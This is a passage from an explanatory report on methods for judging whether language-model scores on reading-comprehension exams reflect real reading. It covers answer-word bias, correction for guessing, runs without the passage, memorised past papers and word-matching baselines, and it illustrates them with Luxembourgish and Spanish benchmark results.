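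It is hard to predict which answer a model will favour. *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "no" on yes/no questions and a more even spread on four-option questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) took questions about legal texts that offered two named options and reworded them as yes/no questions. In English, the five models then gave the answer that corresponds to "no" between 31% and 203% more often. They mostly favoured "no" even when he asked whether they disagreed, so they weren't simply rejecting the statements. He found no consistent pattern in German or Polish.

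A later study with newer models did find a lean towards "no" in German. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to judge short moral stories in six languages. They asked each question both ways round, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Every model leaned towards "no" in every language, by 11 percentage points on average. Moral stories have no answer key, so these results don't show how many exam items a model would get wrong because of such a lean.

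A model that seems to prefer a particular answer word may instead prefer its position in the list. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) separates the two preferences by swapping the order of "true" and "false". In its tests of multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept answering "true" after the swap, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept choosing whichever answer came first.

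The Luxembourgish results may show the same problem. At least 20 of the 22 small models scored below 50% on the true/false items, although random guessing would put about half of them above 50%. Four of them got exactly 62 of the 152 items right, and another four models, including Qwen 2 0.5B and Le Chat, got between 60 and 63. This clustering would make sense if these models gave the same answer to nearly every item and that answer was correct for about 62 of them. Always giving the opposite answer would then score about 90, or 59%, which is only slightly below GPT-4o mini's 94. Invalid replies could also have lowered the scores. Counting the items whose correct answer is "true" would quickly test this explanation, but Lothritz and Cabot don't report that number.

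Current models can still do poorly on true/false items, and raw scores hide part of this weakness because guessing alone gets about half of the items right. *EduArt* (2026), an art history benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 96.5% of single-answer multiple-choice questions correctly but 58.7% of true/false questions, or 17% after correction for guessing. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), which covers a project management method, reports a smaller gap, with averages of 94.45% for single-answer questions and 87.5% for true/false, on 32 questions of each type.

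### Partial knowledge

A test taker who can rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. The correction formula turns that 50% into 33%, as if the person knew a third of the answers and nothing about the rest. That may be fair as partial credit, but the corrected score is no longer the share of items the person knows. Good distractors can make the formula give too little credit, because a model that half understands a passage may choose a tempting wrong option more often than a blind guesser would.

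Research on human test takers suggests that the number of options matters less than the guessing floors imply. Michael Rodriguez's *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005) combined 80 years of studies and concluded that three options are usually enough. Three-option items take less time, so a test can include more of them without losing quality. Few people choose the weakest distractor in a typical four-option item, so removing it changes little. Item results would be needed to tell whether the same distractors are weak for a model.

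### Items that leave less room for luck

Adding options lowers the score expected from guessing, to 20% with five options and 9% with eleven. Song and colleagues tested both five and eleven options, and made the last option "something else". With five options on maths problems, GPT-3.5 got 83.7% right when the answer was one of the listed numbers, but only 16.7% when it was "something else". GPT-4o showed no such drop, scoring 91.3% and 97.7% respectively.

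Adding "not stated" as an option to true/false reading items lowers the score expected from guessing to 33%, but the same caution applies. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models a third answer, "neither true nor false". A medical version of Llama 3 8B never used it in three sets of statements, so it got every statement wrong where that was the correct answer. Gemma 2 9B used it for 93% of the statements about cities where it was correct, but also for 39% of the true ones. A statement that a text doesn't settle differs from one that is neither true nor false, but a "not stated" option still needs testing before anyone relies on it.

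*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) proposes asking the same question several times with altered options and giving credit only for consistently correct answers. With five options, a blind guesser would answer ten versions of a question correctly about once in ten million attempts. Repetition removes lucky guesses but not correct answers based on a cue in the key, because the cue is there every time.

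For true/false items, the most direct remedy is to write a true and a false version of each statement and give credit only if the model judges both correctly. A model that answers "true" with probability q, regardless of the statement, gets both right with probability q × (1 − q). This is highest, at 25%, when the model guesses each answer equally often, and falls to zero when it always gives the same answer, so favouring one answer can no longer raise the score.

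Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used this scoring in *One Thousand and One Pairs* for 1,001 pairs of statements about 67 novels. They gave each model the whole book and one statement at a time. GPT-4o got 55.8% of its pairs right, and none of the models with downloadable weights reached 25%. In a sample of single statements, human readers agreed with the key on 97.4%.

Writing the second version takes care. Karpinska and colleagues paid most of their writers three to five dollars per pair. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, had Claude write pairs from the full text of a book, and 11.5% of the statements they checked were invalid, often because the "false" version was true. Giving Claude summaries and chapter outlines instead lowered that only to 9.1%. A Luxembourgish speaker would have to check each of the 152 new statements.

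Scoring by set needs no new statements. If a passage has four true/false statements and the model earns credit only for getting all four right, the score expected from guessing drops to 1/16, or about 6%. Questions that ask for all the correct options in a list are similar, but most models tested in *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) picked too few options. The best of the 27 models, OpenAI's o3, chose exactly the right set 41.8% of the time, although 87.5% of the options it picked were correct. Telling three models how many options were correct raised their average from 33.0% to 54.0%. Separate true/false judgements avoid this problem because the model has to answer every statement.

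Scoring statements in sets also leaves fewer results to count. Grouping the 152 Luxembourgish statements in fours would give 38 sets and increase the margin of error for a score near 50% from about 8 percentage points to about 15.

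## Checking whether the passage is needed

The correction for guessing assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one blindly. On a reading item, however, the model can also use information in the question and options. One question about Mill Street Pool was "Who can swim without paying?", and the options were a girl of five with her father, a girl of eight with her mother, and a man alone. Most people would pick the five-year-old without seeing the notice, because many pools let small children in free, and a model that does the same still gains a point towards its reading score.

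Passage independence is the degree to which test takers can answer a reading item without reading the passage. Anyone who has the full exam can measure it with little more compute than the original run used.

### Running the test

The evaluator runs every reading item with the whole passage, with only part of it and with none of it, keeping the question, options, instruction and marking the same. The evaluator can then compare the score without the passage to the chance score, as a lower reference point, and to the score with the whole passage, as an upper one.

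In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) define guessability as accuracy without the text, answerability as accuracy with it, and text informativity as the difference. They tried the method on B1 items from free German courses by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Six native speakers judged each option right or wrong, first by guessing and then with the text. The text raised the speakers' accuracy by 29 percentage points and GPT-4's by 27.

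The six also rated the items for quality. They were told that a good item should not be answerable from world knowledge alone, yet their ratings had no clear relation to how guessable the items were. So reading through the items is a poor substitute for running the test.

Some models refuse to guess without the text, as Llama 2 often did by replying that it was difficult to say. Counting these refusals as wrong answers makes the items look more dependent on the text than they are. The instruction should therefore ask for a best guess, and the evaluator should report any remaining refusals separately, with the other invalid replies.

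Random guessing on 26 four-option items gives 11 or more correct answers about 4% of the time, so a score below 11 without the passages could easily be luck.

A run without passages could also help explain the weak B1 reading section in the Luxembourgish exams, where the five strongest models got 10 or 11 of 26 items right. If their B1 scores stayed about the same without the passages while their B2 scores fell from 21 or 22 to near chance, the most likely fault would be missing or mismatched B1 passages. If removing the passages changed many of the models' B1 answers, a wrong answer key would be more likely.

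### The effective number of options

Section scores don't show which items are weak, and a single correct answer may be luck. Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022), in *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, used the probability that a model gives each option instead. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The effective number of options is N = 2^H. It is 1 when the model is certain and equals the real number of options when the model considers them all equally likely.

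One of their examples is the question "Mina's sister's name is:", with the options Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. The passage describes some friends' clothes and mentions Mina's sister Emma. Nobody needs it to rule out David. If a model without the passage divides its probability evenly among the three girls' names, the item has three effective options, and its real chance floor is 33% instead of 25%. These are some other possible cases:

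| Probabilities of the four options | Entropy in bits | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3%, 0% | 1.58 | 3.0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 | 2.6 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.24 | 1.2 |

Their second measure is the entropy without the passage minus the entropy with it, which approximates mutual information. If adding the passage moves a model from the second row to the last, the passage supplied 1.34 bits. A value near zero can mean either that the model could already answer without the passage or that it still can't answer with it. A few questions had negative values. The system without the passage did badly on these because the passage contradicted what people would normally expect.

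A low effective number shows that a model is confident, so the measure is useful only if confidence matches accuracy. For this reason, Liusie and colleagues first adjusted their systems' probabilities, which were about five points too high. Some commercial models don't give users these probabilities, but users can roughly estimate them by asking the question many times, with the options in a new order each time, and counting the answers.

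The main test used RACE++, a large collection of English reading questions for Chinese students from middle school to college. One version of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, was trained on questions with their passages, and another on the same questions without them. On 5,642 new questions, the first version got 85.0% right and the second 57.3%, while random guessing would get 25%. After correction for guessing, the version trained without passages scored 43%.

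The version trained on RACE++ without passages had seen about 100,000 items from the same source, so it could learn how these item writers tend to phrase correct options, as well as which answers are generally plausible. Versions trained without passages on two other question sets got only 38.7% and 31.3% on RACE++, though those sets were much smaller, which may explain part of the gap. The RACE++ version also got 54.0% on a set of questions about everyday situations, which Liusie and colleagues took as a sign of a general skill. Its score on RACE++ probably reflects both this skill and the item writers' habits.

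Raina and Gales also checked whether people can guess the same items. Without the passages, three graduate students got 91.7% right on the 100 items with the lowest effective number of options and 31.7% on the 100 with the highest. On the 50 items with the lowest mutual information, the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 25 points but the system's by only 3, so a passage that adds almost nothing for a model may still help a person. Graduate students know more than most exam candidates, and an item that passes this check can be bad for other reasons. Their Cambridge group works with the university's exam board, and *Analysis of the Cambridge Multiple-Choice Questions Reading Dataset* (2023) extends the analysis to real exam items with records of how candidates answered.

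### Listening tests and partial passages

In a follow-up, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, took systems trained on RACE++ and ran them on transcribed speech. DREAM contains questions about dialogues from exams in English as a foreign language. IBM-Debater has 200 speeches on controversial topics, and the system has to decide whether each one argues for or against. These are the scores, in per cent:

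| Test | Chance floor | Without text | Without text, corrected | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 25.0 | 59.1 | 45 | 86.8 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 46.1 | 19 | 86.0 |
| IBM-Debater | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 65.0 |

The dialogue questions are much harder to answer without the passage than the reading questions are. One plausible reason is that they ask what invented people plan to do or buy, which general knowledge rarely settles. The debate questions give no clue to their answers, because each topic has speeches on both sides. Exam writers could copy this by asking the same question about two passages with opposite answers.

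Raina and colleagues also gave the system only the first part of each text and increased its length in steps of 10%. On the reading tests, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line, so the answers were spread through the passages. On the debate speeches, it rose quickly and then levelled off. The first fifth of a speech gave 64.5%, almost as high as with the full text, while the last fifth gave 52.5%. The system could only process the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of speeches that averaged about 1,000, so this "last" fifth usually came from the middle of the speech. With 200 speeches, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. For an exam, a curve that levels off early would mean the questions mostly test the opening sentences.

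### Students who answer without the passage

Students can answer reading questions without the passage too. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill* (1997), trace the finding back to studies from 1972 and 1973. The best-known experiment, reported by Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (1990), used the SAT, an admission test for American universities. Without the passages, 197 college students scored well above chance on the reading questions. Those who did well also tended to have high verbal SAT scores, and the items that were hard without the passages tended to be hard for ordinary test takers too. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task measured, to a substantial degree, things unrelated to understanding the passages.

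Freedle and Kostin, two researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, replied in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?* (1994). They studied what makes a reading item hard for people who have the passage, using 65 features of items from the SAT and other entrance exams. Of these features, 46 described the passage and 19 the question. According to *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the 1995 answer by Katz and colleagues, the passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variation in difficulty and the question features explained little. If test takers had ignored the passages, the passage features should not have mattered so much. Freedle and Kostin also thought it unlikely that students skip the passages in a real exam.

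These findings are compatible, because the first concerns what students can do without a passage and the second what they do with one. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, then found a weakness in the experiments without passages. Students guessed correctly more often when they saw more questions about the same missing passage together, because each question reveals a little of the text. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, had already asked students how they managed without passages. Students most often reported choosing answers consistent with the other questions or working out the passage's theme from the whole set, and these strategies succeeded more often than others.

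The size of the effect is harder to determine. Viadero (1994), in the *Education Week* item *Testing Column*, reported that Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who had no passages with 10,000 who did, and that the groups differed by up to 21 points on some items. This maximum difference is small, but Powers and Wilson described the 350 as verbally able, so the comparison probably understates how much the passages help. A 1999 study of the revised test, *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, again found scores far above chance and classified more than 60% of the items as flawed.

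Both sides accepted that students can beat chance without the passages. They never agreed on whether this made the test invalid, and Freedle and Kostin concluded in 1996 that the SAT "probably" measured reading as intended. The practical lesson for evaluators is to send each item to the model in a separate prompt. If the benchmark normally shows all the questions about a passage together, a second run with the questions together will show how much they reveal about one another's answers.

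### Knowledge, cues and memory

A model can answer correctly without the passage for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. It may be able to answer from general knowledge, as in the swimming pool question. The item may contain a cue, as when David is one of the options for a sister's name. Or the model may have memorised the question and its answer from a published past paper.

Questions about new texts remove the third reason and much of the first. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OKBench*, used GPT-4.1 to write four-option questions about news articles from the previous 24 hours. They told it to write questions that nobody could answer without the article, and a second step discarded unclear ones. They then tested models on 2,350 questions from 22 March 2025. The table shows the scores without the article, in per cent, of the smallest and largest models in three families:

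| Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 31.1 | 54.0 |
| Llama | 26.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen | 28.2 | 56.3 |

With the article, most models above roughly three to four billion parameters scored 90% to 95%. The smallest scored only 55% to 60%, so they had trouble reading even when the text contained the answer.

The models' scores without the article can't come from memorised questions, because the questions didn't exist when the models were trained. Li and colleagues attribute the gap above 25% to stories that had been in the news for months, on which larger models have more background. That is probably the main reason, but larger models are also better at spotting cues, and GPT-4.1 may have left some in the answer options it wrote. Some questions, such as one asking when the boxer George Foreman was born, needed no recent news.

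Showing a model one option at a time may help separate knowledge from cues, because the model cannot compare options and pick the one that stands out. Säuberli and Clematide did this with GPT-4 in the German experiment to make its replies easier to process, and it still guessed better than people who saw all the options together. Knowledge therefore explains most of its success, although an option can contain a cue by itself. Many of the texts summarised news stories, and the items that people guessed most easily asked about widely known events. Questions such as "What is the text about?" were hard to guess.

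In older question sets, models can answer a much higher share of questions without the passage. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) started with 37,023 questions from public collections, including RACE, and removed every question that GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B could answer without the document. That left 3,196, or 9%. The filter was strict, since a correct answer from either model was enough to remove a question, and it doesn't separate the three reasons for success from each other or from luck.

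Scores without the passage also depend on the answer format. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested OLMo models, whose training data is public. Without the passage, these models correctly answered 36% to 61% of the questions in one yes/no set, about what guessing would give. On a set that requires the model to supply a phrase from the passage, they got 2% to 6%.

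No-passage scores for today's leading models on CEFR reading sections are hard to find. Exam texts mostly cover familiar subjects such as travel, work and health, and the leading models know far more than those in *OKBench*, so they are likely to score well above chance without the passage on any item that doesn't depend on invented details.

### Memorised past papers

Many exam providers publish old papers with their answer keys, and these may end up in training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a way to check which questions are online. A program searches the web for the first 150 characters of each question and collects the top five snippets. It flags the question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appear in the snippets and the correct answer appears word for word. The check flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used test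 of general and academic knowledge. It misses paraphrased questions, and on true/false items the second condition rules out almost nothing, because the word "true" appears nearly everywhere. Finding a question online also doesn't prove that a model remembers it.

A more direct test compares old papers with a paper published after the model's training. Three exam benchmarks have tried this:

- In *mmJEE-Eval* (2025), on a science exam for entry to Indian engineering institutes, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored 4 to 5 points lower on the 2025 paper than on the papers from 2019 to 2024. Models with downloadable weights did about as well or slightly better, so the new paper was probably not harder. It had only 190 questions, however, which makes a 5-point drop for one model hard to tell from chance.
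- *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall on recent papers.
- *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) compares Vietnam's 2025 national exams with the 2026 ones and allows for the change in human candidates' results. The estimated advantage on the older papers was positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero across ten subjects, and the paper cautions that this doesn't prove there was none.

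Developers usually publish a cutoff date for their training data, but da Silva and Eicher caution in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) that the date is only a rough guide. It doesn't show whether any particular document was in the data, and later updates may add newer texts.

*None of the Others* (2025) replaced the correct option with "none of the others", so that a model could not simply recognise an answer it had seen. Accuracy fell by 57% on average on MMLU, which is public, and by 50% on private university entrance questions from Spain. Some models avoid such options anyway, as the earlier puzzles with a "something else" option showed, so only the difference between the two falls suggests memorisation. That difference may also partly reflect the different content of the two sets.

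Together these results suggest that memory adds a few points at most to scores on school and university exams. Reading exams could be different. A model can answer an old physics question using general knowledge of physics, but it can get the name of Mina's sister only from the passage or from having seen the exam in training. If, without the passages, a model does well on old reading items about invented people but scores at chance on new ones of the same kind, memory is the obvious explanation. Memory is unlikely to help on the Luxembourgish exams, because they are not public.

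Familiarity with a passage can also help a model when the passage is present, and a run without passages won't detect this. Wu and colleagues used Wikipedia's editing history to find later versions of passages from well-known question sets. Models did worse the more a passage differed from the version in their training data, even though it still contained the answer. On the yes/no questions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 71.1% with the most similar passages and 12.5% with the least similar. Human readers showed no such decline.

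That 12.5% is far below the 50% expected by chance, probably because Wu and colleagues had removed every question that the model answered correctly without its passage. The model had answered all the remaining yes/no questions wrongly without the passage, so it would score near zero whenever it ignored it. The fall is real, but the selection exaggerates its size.

For some tasks, removing the passage is not a useful check. *SpecRead* (2026), a benchmark about documents that describe computer chips, includes ten questions about a document's content. The tested model answered six correctly with the document and none without it, so it was not recalling the answers. Other questions ask the model to find a contradiction planted in the document, which is impossible without the document. The same applies to exam tasks in which candidates put sentences back into a text.

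### Reading draws on knowledge

Some researchers argue that testers should not try to remove the effect of prior knowledge from a reading test. As Sorrells and Britton describe this view, readers understand a text by connecting it to what they already know, and the more they know, the more easily they understand it. A test of obscure subjects would keep test-takers from relying on prior knowledge, but it might not measure ordinary reading well.

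The argument is convincing for knowledge that helps someone understand a passage, but much weaker for knowledge that replaces reading it. An item can separate the two if the passage goes against what people expect. If the notice said that children always pay at Mill Street Pool and that adults on their own swim free on Tuesdays, the correct option would be the man alone on a Tuesday. Readers could still use what they know about opening hours and tickets to understand the notice, but anyone who skipped it would probably choose the five-year-old.

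How much knowledge from outside the passage should count depends on the claim being made about the model, as it does when a model works out a Luxembourgish word from German. Even if the claim is that the model can read Luxembourgish, a correct answer without the passage is some evidence for it, because the model had to understand the question and options.

Changing only the passage's language would show how much the language itself matters. Da Silva and Eicher asked five models the same questions about the same articles in English and in other languages, and always had them answer in English. On the harder open questions, scores averaged about 17% lower for the other languages. The gap was slightly larger for articles published after the models' cutoff dates, which makes memory an unlikely explanation. An evaluator could also run the Luxembourgish items with English passages. If the scores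 barely rose, the model's Luxembourgish would not be what was limiting it. Scores close to those without passages would mean that the model was not using the text at all.

### What to do with items that fail

One correct answer without the passage is not enough to flag an item, because it may be a guess. If the evaluator asks each four-option question three times without the passage, in separate prompts and with the options reordered each time, a model that guesses at random has a 1 in 64 chance of getting all three right. In a section of 26 items, guessing would then lead to fewer than one flagged item on average.

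The repair depends on the cause:

- If the question rules out a distractor, the item needs a better one. Replacing David with another girl's name would restore the fourth option in the question about Mina.
- If general knowledge gives the answer, the writer can ask what the text says about the subject, or change a detail in the passage so that the expected answer is wrong.
- If the item comes from a published paper, it needs a new passage and new questions on the same pattern, much as the Spanish study wrote questions modelled on existing exams.

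Deleting failed items is quicker, but the *SCOP* filter left 9% of its questions, and the few that survive such a filter are unlikely to represent the whole exam. Filtering also puts the model used for it at a disadvantage, because the remaining questions are those that model could not guess. Evaluators who delete items should therefore use models outside the comparison to choose them.

An evaluator who can't change an official exam can keep every item and report the score without the passages next to the normal one. A single figure can combine them, using the correction for guessing with the no-passage score in place of the chance floor:

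gain = (score with passage − score without) / (1 − score without)

Suppose model A gets 85% with the passages and 57% without, and model B gets 80% and 30%. A has the higher score, but its gain is 65% and B's is 71%, so B benefits more from the passages. The formula assumes that reading never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so it is unreliable for items whose passages contradict common knowledge, where this may happen.

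A new distractor or a changed detail can make a rewritten item easier or harder for learners, so its printed level no longer applies until testers have tried the item on learners again.

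## Checking whether the answer can be found by matching words

An item that nobody can answer without its passage may still require very little reading. If the correct option repeats words from one sentence in the passage, a test taker can find that sentence and choose the option that looks most like it. This works in difficult texts as well as easy ones.

Here is an invented passage at about C2:

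> The inquiry did not clear the ministry, and showed that it welcomed candour only when nothing changed as a result. Dr Hale resigned in March to teach chemistry at a village school, after the ministry had recorded her misgivings and then deliberately ignored them. Her successor readily mistakes silence for consent.

The table shows three items on the passage. The number in brackets is how many of each option's content words (words other than "the", "she", "to" and the like) also occur in the passage.

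| Question | A | B | C | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did Dr Hale do in March? | She resigned to teach at a school (3 of 3) | She led the inquiry (1 of 2) | She returned to the ministry (1 of 2) | A |
| What did the ministry do about Dr Hale's doubts? | It laid them bare at the inquiry (3 of 3) | It passed them to her successor (1 of 2) | It kept a record but took no action (0 of 4) | C |
| What is the writer's attitude to the ministry? | Admiring (0 of 1) | Scornful (0 of 1) | Indifferent (0 of 1) | B |

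Words such as "candour", "minuted" and "adept" make the passage hard, but the first item depends on none of them. An A2 learner who finds "March" and then "teach" and "school" will choose A, and that will count as a correct C2 answer. The second item requires the reader to know that "minuted" means written down, and the option that copies the passage's wording is wrong. No single sentence answers the third item, because all three sentences convey the writer's scorn.

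### A baseline that only counts words

A short program can run this strategy on a whole exam. For each option it calculates

overlap = (content words of the option that occur in the passage) / (all content words of the option)

and it chooses the option with the highest overlap, guessing if there is a tie. On the three items above it gets the first right and the second wrong, and it has a one in three chance on the third. Its expected score is 1.33 out of 3, or 44%, against a chance floor of 33%.

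The program has no general knowledge and no stored past exam papers, so a score clearly above the floor has to come from the wording of the items. Dividing the number of shared words by the option's length stops long options from scoring higher just because they have more words. The program should also treat "teach" and "teaches" as the same word. In languages where endings change a lot, such as Greek, a program that compares whole words will miss many matches. True/false items have no competing options, so the evaluator can instead check whether true statements share more words with the passage than false ones do.

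In *RACE*, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) ran a slightly more elaborate version on the English exam questions that RACE++ later extended. Their program joined the question to each option and found the best-matching stretch of the passage, giving rare words more weight. It scored 37.3% on middle-school exams and 30.4% on high-school exams, or 16% and 7% after correction for guessing, which gives about 25%. On MCTest, a set of stories for seven-year-olds, the same method scored 51.5%, or 35% after correction. Matching worked less well on the harder exams. However, these figures show only what a crude rule can do, whereas a language model also recognises synonyms.

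People can run a similar check. According to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025), Pang and colleagues (2021) let readers use text search to identify questions that could be answered quickly without reading the full text.

### One sentence, several sentences or the whole text

Matching is most useful on local items, which the reader can answer from one sentence. For *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025) had three experts label 776 statements from English exams in China by how much of the passage a reader needs. Half (388) needed one sentence and 243 needed several. For the other 145, the passage didn't contain enough information to decide.

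The experts also labelled how far each statement was from the wording of the text. Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a story about Mia, who bakes. "Mia's specialty was a chocolate cake" copies a sentence almost exactly. The reader can infer that her cake was better than the other contestants' from one sentence, which says that she won first place. Inferring that her success made her think of becoming a professional baker takes two sentences, one about the win and one about culinary school. Of the 631 statements that could be judged true or false from the passage, 123 (19%) needed only word matching, 189 (30%) needed the reader to recognise a paraphrase and 319 (51%) needed an inference. The experts turned false statements into true ones before labelling them, so these figures don't show whether copied wording points to the correct answer.

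In RACE, online workers labelled 500 questions in a similar way. Word matching was enough for 29.4% of the middle-school questions and 11.3% of the high-school ones, but the share that needed several sentences differed little, at 22.6% and 26.9%. The high-school questions seem to differ more in how far their wording departs from the text than in how much of the text students must read. RACE also has global items, such as choosing the best title or naming the writer's attitude, which depend on the whole text.

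A benchmark's developers can use a model to sort items this way. On a 100-point measure averaged over the categories, GPT-4o scored 74.8 at labelling how much text an item requires, while experts scored 87.0. A Mistral model scored 82.0 at labelling three degrees of rewording, while experts scored 84.9. The labels are good enough for a first sort, but a human should check them before anyone reports separate scores for local and global items.

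A low score on one kind of item still needs checking for faults. In *MRCEval* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of questions about single facts, but only 38.2% of questions about how people and things in a text are related. All 28 models scored between about 31% and 41% on the relation questions, including a small Mistral model at 30.9%. Such similar scores suggest that the questions, which GPT-4o wrote, are faulty, as they did in the B1 reading section of the Luxembourgish exams.

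### The Spanish study

Copied words led most models to the wrong answer on one item in TELEIA, a 100-item benchmark of Spanish. Mayor-Rocher, Melero and colleagues ran eight models on it in 2024 for *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language*. The first part has 34 items on word formation and meaning, modelled on a Spanish university entrance exam. The second has 36 reading items modelled on SIELE, a certificate for foreign learners, and the third has 30 grammar items modelled on a placement test by the Instituto Cervantes, Spain's public language institute.

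They also gave the models the original exams, to see whether the newly written items behaved like them. The percentages they report convert into these numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Reading, original (of 36) | Reading, new | Word formation and meaning, original (of 34) | Word formation and meaning, new | Grammar, original (of 30) | Grammar, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35 | 35 | 28 | 27 | 24 | 24 |
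| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 15 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 32 | 24 | 24 | 14 | 15 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 28 | 16 | 19 | 14 | 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 28 | 18 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Occiglot 7B | 24 | 28 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Yi 6B | 20 | 24 | 21 | 22 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 20 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| All eight | 207 | 228 | 157 | 157 | 110 | 114 |

GPT-4 got 97% of the new reading items right and 79% of those on word formation and meaning. (The paper gives Gemma's score on the new items in that part as 55.08%, which is not possible with 34 items. The nearest possible score is 19, or 55.88%.) The models did no better on the public originals, so memory probably played little part. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues concluded that the new items work like the old ones. That is convincing for word formation and meaning, where the totals are identical, but the new reading items were easier. The models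 got 79% of them right overall, against 72% of the originals, and Gemma got eight more right.

In the third of the reading part's four texts, Julia writes to her friend Carmen about a work project and complains about the mosquitoes, which are everywhere and bite at any hour of the day. The item asks what Julia warns Carmen about. Its options are that the mosquitoes bite only at night, that there are many of them (the key), and that there are few of them but they bite at any hour of the day. The last option repeats six consecutive words of the Spanish text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose the key, and the other six models chose the last option. The word-counting program makes the same mistake when run on Julia's sentences about mosquitoes.

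Mayor-Rocher and colleagues think that the repeated sequence misled the models, which is plausible. The models may instead have failed to infer "many" from "everywhere", in which case they might have chosen any false option. Rerunning the item with "round the clock" in place of "at any hour of the day" in the distractor would help to separate the two explanations.

Three other items each had wrong answers from six of the eight models, and word overlap explains these errors less well. One asks which of three travellers changed their mind about a cathedral, and five models chose a person whose interview also mentions a cathedral. Another asks who will get a present, and five models chose Andrea, the person the message is addressed to, although the present is for her colleague Juan. On the third, six models said that Julia's team includes a sailor, a word that doesn't occur in the text. The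 first two require the reader to keep track of people across sentences.

Longer texts did not produce more errors. The highest and lowest error rates both came from very short texts:

| Text | Words | Items | Errors by the eight models | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about a childhood trip | 469 | 12 | 28 of 96 | 29.2% |
| Message about a present | 79 | 6 | 16 of 48 | 33.3% |
| Message about a work project | 316 | 12 | 18 of 96 | 18.8% |
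| Notice for a play | 64 | 6 | 1 of 48 | 2.1% |

The notice lists the place, date, time and price, so a reader can match each option to a line. The one recorded error on this text was on a faulty item. The key says that people can buy tickets online, but the option giving the starting time is also correct according to the notice. The paper reports an error rate of 0.5% for the last text, but one error in 48 answers is 2.1%. Its error counts add up to 63, while the models' scores imply 60.

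Among newer models, Gemma's next version got 34 of the 36 reading items right and Llama 3.1 got all of them, so the mosquito item is more useful for showing how such traps work than for judging current models.

### Inflation and deflation from the same cue

Copied wording raises a score when it is in the key and lowers it when it is in a distractor. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the items in a three-option exam. On the rest it chooses the option with the most copied words if one stands out, and otherwise guesses. Its score then depends on where the exam writers put the copied words:

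| Copied words are in the key | Copied words are in a distractor | No option stands out | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of items | 0% | 100% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 81.7% | 73% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 61.7% | 43% |

The model's Spanish is the same in all three rows, but its score varies by 20 points, and by 30 after correction for guessing.

On a three-option exam, the word-counting program scores at chance if copied words are in the key on one third of the items where an option stands out. Writers who react to the problem by putting copied words only in distractors create a new cue, because test takers can then beat chance by avoiding the option that looks most like the text. A program score far below chance is therefore also a warning.

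### Cutting and shuffling the passage

Researchers have also changed the passage to see which parts of it a model uses. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) did this with several tests, including one drawn from children's books, in which a model read 20 sentences and filled a gap in the next one. When the model saw only the last of the 20 sentences, it did about as well on names (22.8% against 22.6%) and slightly better on prepositions (37.9% against 34.1%), but worse on common nouns. The task therefore mostly didn't test reading a long passage, although the 20 sentences made it look as if it did. Kaushik and Lipton advised developers to report how much of the text a model needs.

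Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) did this in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, with 12 kinds of change on ten question sets. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on normal questions and then tested it on altered ones. The table gives some of the results for RACE, and its last column shows how much of the gain from having the passage is left after each change.

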